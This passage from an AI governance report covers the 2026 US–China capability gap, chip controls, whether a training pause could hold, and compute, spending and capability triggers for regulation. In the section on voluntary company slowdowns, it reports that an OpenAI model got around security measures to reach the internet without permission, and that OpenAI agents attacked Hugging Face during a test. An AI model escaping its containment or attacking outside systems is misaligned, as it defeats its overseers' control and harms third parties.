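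Some sources put the gap much lower. Stanford University's AI Index reported that it had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. These figures don't contradict the table, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index, or four months. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024, 8 points would be about seven months.

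Chinese developers came closest to their American rivals in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models on the Artificial Analysis index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index and the best American one 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, so new tests may explain part of the drop in China's relative position.

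Observers also disagree about the trend. CAISI said in the spring that the gap was widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that Artificial Analysis showed a roughly steady gap and that CAISI might have a political agenda. A gap of six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for most of 2026, with a brief narrowing in the summer. Tom's Hardware expects nine months if the tighter controls last.

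### How they responded to tighter controls

The November rule's effect on each developer depended on how it got its chips. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all of that capacity, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

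Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and may not release it before 2027. It instead released GLM-5.4, which applies a new design to an existing model a quarter of the size. The company says the smaller model matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the shortage has pushed Z.ai toward better algorithms, as earlier controls seem to have done with DeepSeek.

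These delays don't isolate the effect of chip controls, because American developers were blocking distillation at the same time. A source blamed the GLM-5.5 delay partly on those safeguards, and Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects blocked distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training. He expects the effect of lost computing power to appear later, because it would hurt the large initial runs that a new flagship needs.

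Other developers are turning to Chinese chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

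### Does a longer lead make AI safer?

The 2013 model implies that a leader who is far ahead can give up part of its lead to improve safety. Some political evidence supports the reverse, that a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. When Kimi K3 narrowed the US lead, the White House adviser David Sacks argued against slowing AI development with excessive regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

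But a country's lead can be much longer than any one company's lead over its domestic competitors. In late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic's best model and the best Chinese one. If Anthropic had delayed a release for six months of safety tests, its American competitors would have passed it long before China's Moonshot did. A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if the leading ones slow down together or their government requires them to.

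The other answer is that a follower who sees no fair way to catch up will take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind developed AI less safely. Pairs of players raced for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a government would act, but the result does challenge the 2013 model, in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless follower could cause one too.

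A follower could also try to slow the leader down. In Clancy and Naugle's model, each state can try to damage the other's access to chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, by means ranging from economic pressure to military attack. They cite Iran's drone strikes on data centers. Those strikes show that data centers are vulnerable, but not that states which fall behind in AI will attack them, because Iran was fighting a war and had no leading AI developers to help. If power is the scarce input, power plants and large data center campuses would be the natural targets, because they are easy to find and take years to replace.

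How the leader got its lead may matter as much as how long the lead is. An American developer can extend its lead by building power plants faster without holding China back, whereas export controls work by holding China back and may raise enmity. In the model, lengthening a 12-month lead to 17 months would make the leader safer only if enmity rose by less than about 43%, for example from 0.5 to below 0.72. Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, so people who agree about the size of the lead can still disagree about whether the controls make AI safer.

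## Whether a pause can hold

A pause halts some defined part of AI development, and each kind of pause lets other parts continue. Competing developers could agree to one, or governments could impose one.

| What stops | What carries on | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a threshold | Smaller runs, research and the use of existing models | Anthropic's delay of its next large run |
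| Release of a finished model | All work inside the company | Anthropic's hold on its Mythos model from February to June |
| Use of a new model to build better ones | Safety research and every other use | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period |
| Chip production | All existing chips | None |
| Data center construction | Existing sites, and usually those with approval | State and local moratoriums |

A hold on release protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use the finished model to build a stronger one. A waiting period temporarily prevents this.

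### How much time a pause can buy

A company can pause on its own, but its rivals may soon pass it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies all paused together, only foreign developers could pass them. But Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

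In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that if the United States and China paused together, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A pause by every state could last until someone cheated or withdrew.

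A government might slow its developers instead of stopping them. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months of progress and continue at a fraction *a* of their normal pace, while Chinese developers continue at a fraction *c* of theirs. The gap shrinks by *c* − *a* months every month, so:

months until China draws level = *L* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

delay to American progress by then = (1 − *a*) × *L* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

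With a lead of eight months, the results are:

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 8 | 8 months |
| Half | Normal | 16 | 8 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 32 | 16 months |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | Never | 3 months every year |

If China keeps its normal pace, the United States can gain only as much time as its lead, whether it stops or slows down. To gain more, it needs something that slows China too. Export controls can do this while Chinese developers are short of chips. Chinese developers also learn by copying American models, so they would probably slow down anyway as they caught up.

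Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the work needs many years, far more than the American lead allows. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

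### What breaking a pause would look like

How easily someone could break a pause depends on which input is scarce when it begins.

| Scarce input | Who must agree | What a breach would look like | How quickly a defector would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The few countries that make them, plus the countries that already hold many | Smuggled chips, a hidden cluster, or declared chips switched to forbidden training | Weeks with existing chips; years to build a new chip supply |
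| Power | Every country that could supply a large site | A new campus, or new generators at an old one | Months if chips are waiting and generators are available; otherwise years |
| Capital | Governments and companies rich enough to pay for a large run themselves | A state subsidy, a hidden budget or unusually large chip orders | At once with rented chips; about half a year with purchased ones |

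A pause needs the fewest countries to hold when chips are the scarce input, because a handful of suppliers can stop new chips, though they can't recall chips already delivered. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B implies that an H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of useful training a day. At that rate, a government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run the size of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 in 19 days. But it could not add many chips to its existing stock until it had its own chip factories.

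If power is scarce, owners may hold chips they can't run, so anyone breaking a pause only has to find electricity. Finding it would be easier to detect than a hidden stock of chips, but many more governments could do it. An American halt to grid connections would not bind China, which has more spare electricity than any rival.

A pause is easiest to start during a capital shortage, because investors have already stopped paying for growth, but such a pause is also the easiest to break. A government willing to spend its own money could expand immediately and cheaply by using the unsold chips and empty data centers.

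### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The agreement they proposed in November 2025 would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council and would try to bring in every other country.

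The agreement sorts training runs by compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would cover training runs smaller than many that companies have already done. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Llama 3.1 405B took ten times as much. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

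Member states would use police, intelligence agencies and sales records to find existing chips, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have physical access to larger clusters of chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense if algorithms don't improve. At the Llama rate, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about three weeks. The agreement therefore also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher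 and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

Members would begin by restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Anyone caught working toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally "other means" to disrupt the project. The proposal does not specify those means, but its main text compares them to past interventions against violations of arms-control agreements.

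The authors admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that leaving chips in place shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, breakout might take a decade or more. The authors would keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

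They see no political will for the full agreement yet, so they propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures. Starting early matters for their plan because every year without records adds chips that inspectors would have to find, and because governments would have to control ordinary use as well as training if a model were dangerous merely to run.

### The "pause button"

Two months earlier, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, had proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a system that governments could use to stop training runs above a limit. It would modify chips to cap how much they can compute or how many can work together. A registry would record where chips go and who uses them, and production quotas, licenses and export controls would limit supply.

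Their examples of limits are looser than MIRI's: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s. They compare enforcement to taxation. A capped chip would block a forbidden run, much as an employer withholds tax before paying wages. Auditors would look for evasion afterwards, and governments could then fine the operator or seize its chips.

The proposals differ mainly on algorithms and timing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the compute limit as algorithms improve, which would be less intrusive than MIRI's restrictions on research. But as the limit fell, monitors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also rely more on chips with built-in enforcement, and they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready. Chips that count their own calculations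 are probably years away, so MIRI's inspectors could begin sooner.

Both plans depend on a small number of chip suppliers. If China became self-sufficient in chips, either plan would need inspectors in Chinese factories from the beginning, and the United States could no longer offer chips in exchange for joining.

### Companies slow down on their own

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company also stopped evaluating and running those models with tools.

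Amodei had called for a slower pace two weeks earlier. He wrote that AI was speeding up AI development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. His essay adopted the goal of "pacing the frontier", the name of an open letter. He had seen little sense in pausing in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He asked for independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among democratic countries, and coordination with China. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

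On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research runs continued.

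Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure for quick releases.

Lifland, whose organization models how fast AI might automate its own development, estimated what each step would achieve:

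| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months until the same point |

He thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. But the explanation for the small number is plausible, which is that Anthropic's research continued during the delay and let much of the progress continue too.

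Outsiders can't confirm even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month. The post accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Independent evaluators could check such claims, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised.

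Anthropic's building plans continued through its pause. The prospectus that disclosed the delay also listed hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, and the company raised more money weeks later. The measures Amodei announced concern training, staff and security, not orders for chips or data centers. At the recent growth rate, the world's installed compute rises by about 12% in six weeks, so a delayed run can start with more chips than it would have had. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so it's harder to tell whether its pause changed its plans.

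On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another kind of limit, a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence that would rise as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, OpenAI suggested tracking this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently. Amodei would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no specific values for these thresholds. Training compute is a cruder measure of danger than either, but inspectors from rival countries could agree on how to count it.

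### What governments have agreed

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and is voluntary, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It makes safety practices more uniform but doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

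The United States and China agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that the United States was tightening its limits on Chinese access to chips.

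VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, neither side can say exactly what would break it. Still, the two governments have shown they can cooperate on a risk both fear. They haven't publicly discussed limits on training, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

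### Why a pause may be infeasible

One reason to doubt that a pause can hold is the reward for breaking it. Leading companies are months apart, and a country with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in weeks. The longest pauses need the most participants, including the governments that trust each other least. Those participants would also have to restrict research, which needs little equipment and leaves little for inspectors to find.

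The pauses of 2026 fit this view. They lasted weeks, and the companies set the terms themselves and kept buying compute. Companies have trouble going further together because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this seems to describe a pause without China, and he would like Amodei to say whether he would want one that included everybody. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, concern whether a pause is desirable rather than whether it could hold.

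Doubts about whether a pause can hold are strongest when power or capital is scarce, because chips are then easy to find and a defector needs only electricity or money. The doubts are weaker when chips are scarce, provided that nobody has hidden a large stock.

### Why a pause may be feasible

One argument that a pause could hold is that it would need few participants at first. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and only a few factories make the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a leading company can stop a large training run without collapsing. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's essay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

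Chips that let one side break a pause quickly also let the other side respond quickly, which reduces the gain from breaking it. If inspectors at every large site would notice forbidden training within a week, the other side could restart its own training the following week, leaving the defector with about a week's head start. A government would be risking a great deal for a small lead. This deterrent works only if nobody has a large hidden site and each side has enough compute to respond to the other.

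The second condition is hard to meet while China is short of chips. If America broke the agreement, China could not keep up, so Beijing would have reason to demand limits on American chips or more chips of its own before signing. The shortage therefore makes China less willing to agree to a pause, even though it makes a pause easier to enforce against China. Washington could offer chips for permitted uses inside monitored sites, as MIRI suggests, but those chips would also shorten China's breakout time.

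If the United States ran short of electricity, American companies would own more chips than they could run. Beijing could fear that the companies would switch on the idle chips as soon as new power plants opened, so an agreement would have to cover stored chips as well as working ones. China would also have less to gain from a pause, since the shortage would already be narrowing the American lead.

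If capital were scarce, AI companies might welcome a pause. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits them financially because each new model costs more than the last. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company loses orders when developers train fewer models, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Chip makers and builders would bear most of the cost of a pause, which would give them a strong reason to look for a government willing to pay for the next model.

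## Rules that work whichever input is scarce

Every rule on AI needs a trigger, a measurable threshold that determines whom the rule covers. When a different input becomes scarce, developers change how they build AI, and a trigger that once covered the right companies may stop covering them. The table compares five triggers that governments and a grid operator have adopted or proposed.

| Rule | Trigger | If chips are scarce | If power is scarce | If capital is scarce |
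|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Covers the leaders but misses followers who copy stronger models | Covers a run split across sites only if someone adds up the parts | Misses developers who spend on inference instead of training |
| Illinois law | 10²⁶ FLOP; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same, with a higher line | Same | Also drops a developer whose sales fall below the line |
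| US export rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP for Chinese and other covered companies | Covers any sizable cluster, and operators fear losing supplies | Counts chips that have no power to run | Covers the same chips, but operators with spare capacity have more reason to cheat |
| New York's order | 50 MW | Blocks sites that developers may not need yet | Blocks large sites, so developers build smaller ones or leave | Has few projects to block |
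| PJM's proposed grid terms | 50 MW | Cover the same sites, with little effect on compute | Miss sites that leave the grid | Have few projects to cover |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Illinois, California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Illinois imposes its heaviest duties, including a yearly outside audit from 2028, only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

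New York's order covers data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), so a developer can't avoid it by promising to run a large site at half power. But the amount of compute that 50 MW can power grows as chips become more efficient. It can run about 38,000 H100s now, and if energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, in three years it will power the equivalent of about 105,000. New York would then have to lower its threshold to 18 MW to cover the same amount of compute.

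Electricity tariffs have the same weakness, and they apply only to customers who buy from the grid. The New York legislature's bill would create a separate utility rate for data centers, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026).

### How a compute threshold wears out

A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more ordinary models, because training runs keep growing. It also misses a growing number of powerful models, because developers need less and less training compute to reach the same ability.

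About 20 models had passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Only a handful had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators with few technical staff would then have to divide their attention among many models that are no longer near the frontier.

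Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in about two years.

Ansari describes other ways models can become more capable without much more training compute. One is to use more compute at inference, for example by having a model reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

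A developer could also use distillation, by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and selling a smaller model trained on its answers. This gets around only those rules that are limited to released models, because the teacher exceeds the threshold. Illinois's law closes part of the gap by making large developers assess the risks of using their models internally. It does less to address companies that distill from someone else's model, since they never train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when they assess distilled models.

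Even counting the compute is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate training data, to repeat work after a crash, or to try a technique that failed. A model that keeps learning from its users might never finish training. Developers have an incentive to count in whatever way keeps them under the threshold, and two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

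Splitting a training run into smaller jobs makes it harder to check. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the open model BLOOM could have appeared as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Ansari concludes that tools based only on training compute need continual adjustment, and that regulators will eventually have to supplement them with tests of what models can do.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators relied on training compute because, while capability came mainly from larger pretraining runs, they could track the chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model could do. Tracking and prediction both become harder as more of the improvement comes from other sources.

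### Triggers joined by "or"

Illinois imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that cross both of its thresholds, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either one. If crossing either threshold were enough, a developer would have to stay below both.

An "or" rule works best when its triggers measure different things. FLOP and TPP both measure arithmetic, so a developer that gets more ability from less arithmetic may slip under both. A better combination would cover any developer that passes a line for training compute, spending or chips under its control:

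- **Chips scarce.** Followers try to do more with less training compute, but high chip prices push up their spending.
- **Power scarce.** Developers scatter their sites, but the total number of chips they control stays the same.
- **Capital scarce.** Spending falls, but the chips that developers already have still count.

The chip count should include rented chips, or it would miss developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs. The count also works well when training is spread across many sites, because that takes just as many chips in total. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant for the same reason.

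### Rules on developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, and expect that list to change more slowly than the models do.

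Some proposals for AI regulation compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because nothing the manufacturer does later makes a shipped pill more dangerous. But a bank's failure in one process can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer can likewise create risks by letting a spy steal a valuable algorithm, failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or combining two models that are harmless separately. None of these risks depends on the training compute of a single model.

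A spending trigger covers a developer whichever input is expensive, because chips, electricity and salaries all cost money. It is weakest in a capital shortage, when a developer that has already paid for many chips could train a frontier model without spending much. A government could also lend its favored developer chips for free, so the law would have to count such chips at their market price.

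Revenue is a worse measure than spending, because investors can pay for years of development before customers do. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was a fifth of Illinois's revenue threshold, yet its GLM-5.2 was within about six months of the best American models in June 2026.

It also matters who writes the rules for developers. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization that would bind all frontier developers. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. An industry body could revise its rules faster than Congress can change laws, but critics expect that the companies would capture it or that its rules would stifle them.

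### Thresholds on tested capabilities

A test of what a model can do should identify a capable model however its developer built it. The United States has had a voluntary version since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order rules out using this system to require licenses.

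This kind of trigger works equally well in all three worlds because it doesn't measure inputs. But dangerous abilities usually appear during training, so a test before release comes too late to prevent theft or misuse inside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. They also point out that researchers disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive.

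Regulators could use compute or spending to decide who has to run the tests, and use the results to decide what further duties apply. A developer then couldn't avoid those duties by not testing.

### Conditions on whatever a developer needs

Governments could attach the same safety conditions to every permission a developer might need, such as a chip license, a power connection or a public loan guarantee. When the scarce input changed, the conditions would already apply to the new one.

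Officials already attach conditions that have little to do with the permission itself. New York's order tells the state's development agency to help communities negotiate benefits from data center developers, including money for childcare and schools and a role for unions in hiring. The state may also require developers to contribute to grid improvements and an insurance pool, but none of these conditions concerns the models.

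Utilities and permitting agencies aren't equipped to judge a model, but they could check a certificate. A national AI regulator would test the developer's procedures, and the export bureau, utility commission or public lender would refuse large requests from developers without its certificate. Congress would have to authorize this requirement, and it would have to apply nationwide, or data centers would move to more lenient states, as an executive says in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*.

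Conditions on licenses, permits and public funding affect developers only when they need one of these from the government. When chips are scarce, export licenses give the government influence over foreign sites, but American companies need no license to install chips at home. When power is scarce, most new sites need a permit even if they generate their own electricity. When capital is scarce, the government has influence over companies that want public money, but a company that can pay from its profits doesn't need it. A developer that already has enough chips, power and capital wouldn't need to ask the government for anything, so these conditions can supplement a direct rule on developers but not replace one.

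### Thresholds that change on a schedule

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold as technology develops, but the law sets no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and a warning that such updates tend to come late. Sastry and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of which technology the controls should cover.

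A schedule first needs a purpose, because the two obvious ones call for opposite changes. If the rule should cover only the most advanced models, the line has to rise with the largest training runs, recently about fivefold a year. If it should cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the line has to fall as algorithms improve, perhaps to a third each year. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the two lines after two years would be:

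| Purpose | Line after two years |
|---|---|
| Cover the frontier | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cover a fixed level of ability | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

They differ by a factor of 225. Drafters who put only one number in a law have to choose between these purposes, even if they never discuss it.

A rising compute threshold should follow the largest training run that developers have reported, for example at a tenth of its size. If a shortage of chips, power or money slowed the growth of training runs, a threshold that rose fivefold every year regardless would soon cover nobody. A falling threshold doesn't have this problem, because algorithms can improve even when an input is scarce. But it will eventually cover universities and small companies. Ansari cites research suggesting that a threshold low enough to stop harmful small systems would also disrupt many harmless uses.

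American agencies may need explicit permission to make such changes. As LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize rules of major importance. Congress could write the formula into the law and let the agency depart from it only if it publishes its reasons.

### Standby powers

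A legislature can also authorize emergency measures in advance and specify when officials may use them. For instance, it might let a regulator order a developer to stop a training run for 30 days after a serious accident, and extend the order only if a court agrees.

Without such rules, officials may improvise. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". The claim is hard to reconcile with an order that calls its reviews voluntary, and ARI has an interest in a new federal law. But if the claim is even partly right, officials already use emergency powers without published limits.

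Halting a training run works the same way whichever input is scarce, because the chips are already installed and powered. Officials could order the developer to stop and, if it refused, order the cloud company to suspend the developer's account. Ansari rates cloud suspensions and physical inspections as possible today. PJM's proposed flexible grid connections could serve as a backup.

Governments might eventually enforce rules through the chips themselves. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when its license expires. This still needs research, and other countries would object if a few governments could slow their data centers. Requiring several governments to approve each slowdown might reassure them, but nobody has built a prototype.

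### A developer that replaces training with inference

Suppose a developer wants the performance it would get from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace 99% of the training compute. The estimate is rough and won't hold for every task. If it holds here, the developer could train with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. That training run would need about 1,600 H100s for three months and about 2 MW of power.

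The need for compute returns when people use the model. If 1,000 H100s could answer customers' questions at ordinary settings, the developer would need at least 100,000 to answer them at the higher settings. Those 100,000 chips would draw about 130 MW, and their servers would cost more than $4 billion.

| Trigger | Does it catch the developer? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP of training | No | Whether the rule also counts inference |
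| Revenue above $500 million | Probably, on its own | Illinois also requires 10²⁶ FLOP, so its law doesn't apply |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Perhaps not | Serving customers isn't research |
| $1 billion a year on all computing | Yes, in the year it buys the servers | Over five years, the cost is about $0.9 billion a year, including electricity |
| 50 MW at one site | Yes | Four sites of 33 MW would escape |
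| 12 million TPP | Yes, about 130 times over | Applies only to covered companies using chips abroad |
| Tested capability | Yes | Testers must allow the model as much inference as its users get |

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting inference compute toward the threshold. But if the total includes everyday use, a harmless chatbot with enough users could exceed any threshold. It would be better to count the developer's chips and test the model at the settings that use the most compute.

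A trigger based on total chips would be the hardest input trigger for this developer to avoid. The developer could easily avoid a megawatt rule by spreading its chips over small sites, since answering questions doesn't require them to be in one place, but it would still need all 100,000 chips.

This strategy is most tempting when capital is scarce, because customers pay for inference as they use it, whereas a developer has to pay for training in advance. It is less attractive when chips or power are scarce, because serving so many customers would take far more of both than the strategy saves on training.

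The harder case is a developer that needs only a few very good answers, such as a plan for a cyberattack. If ten chips could answer its questions at ordinary settings, 1,000 chips could answer them using 100 times the compute per answer. Those 1,000 chips would draw just over 1 MW and cost about $40 million. Every domestic trigger based on inputs would miss this developer, and a capability test would catch it only if the developer had to submit its model.

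### What the extra triggers cost

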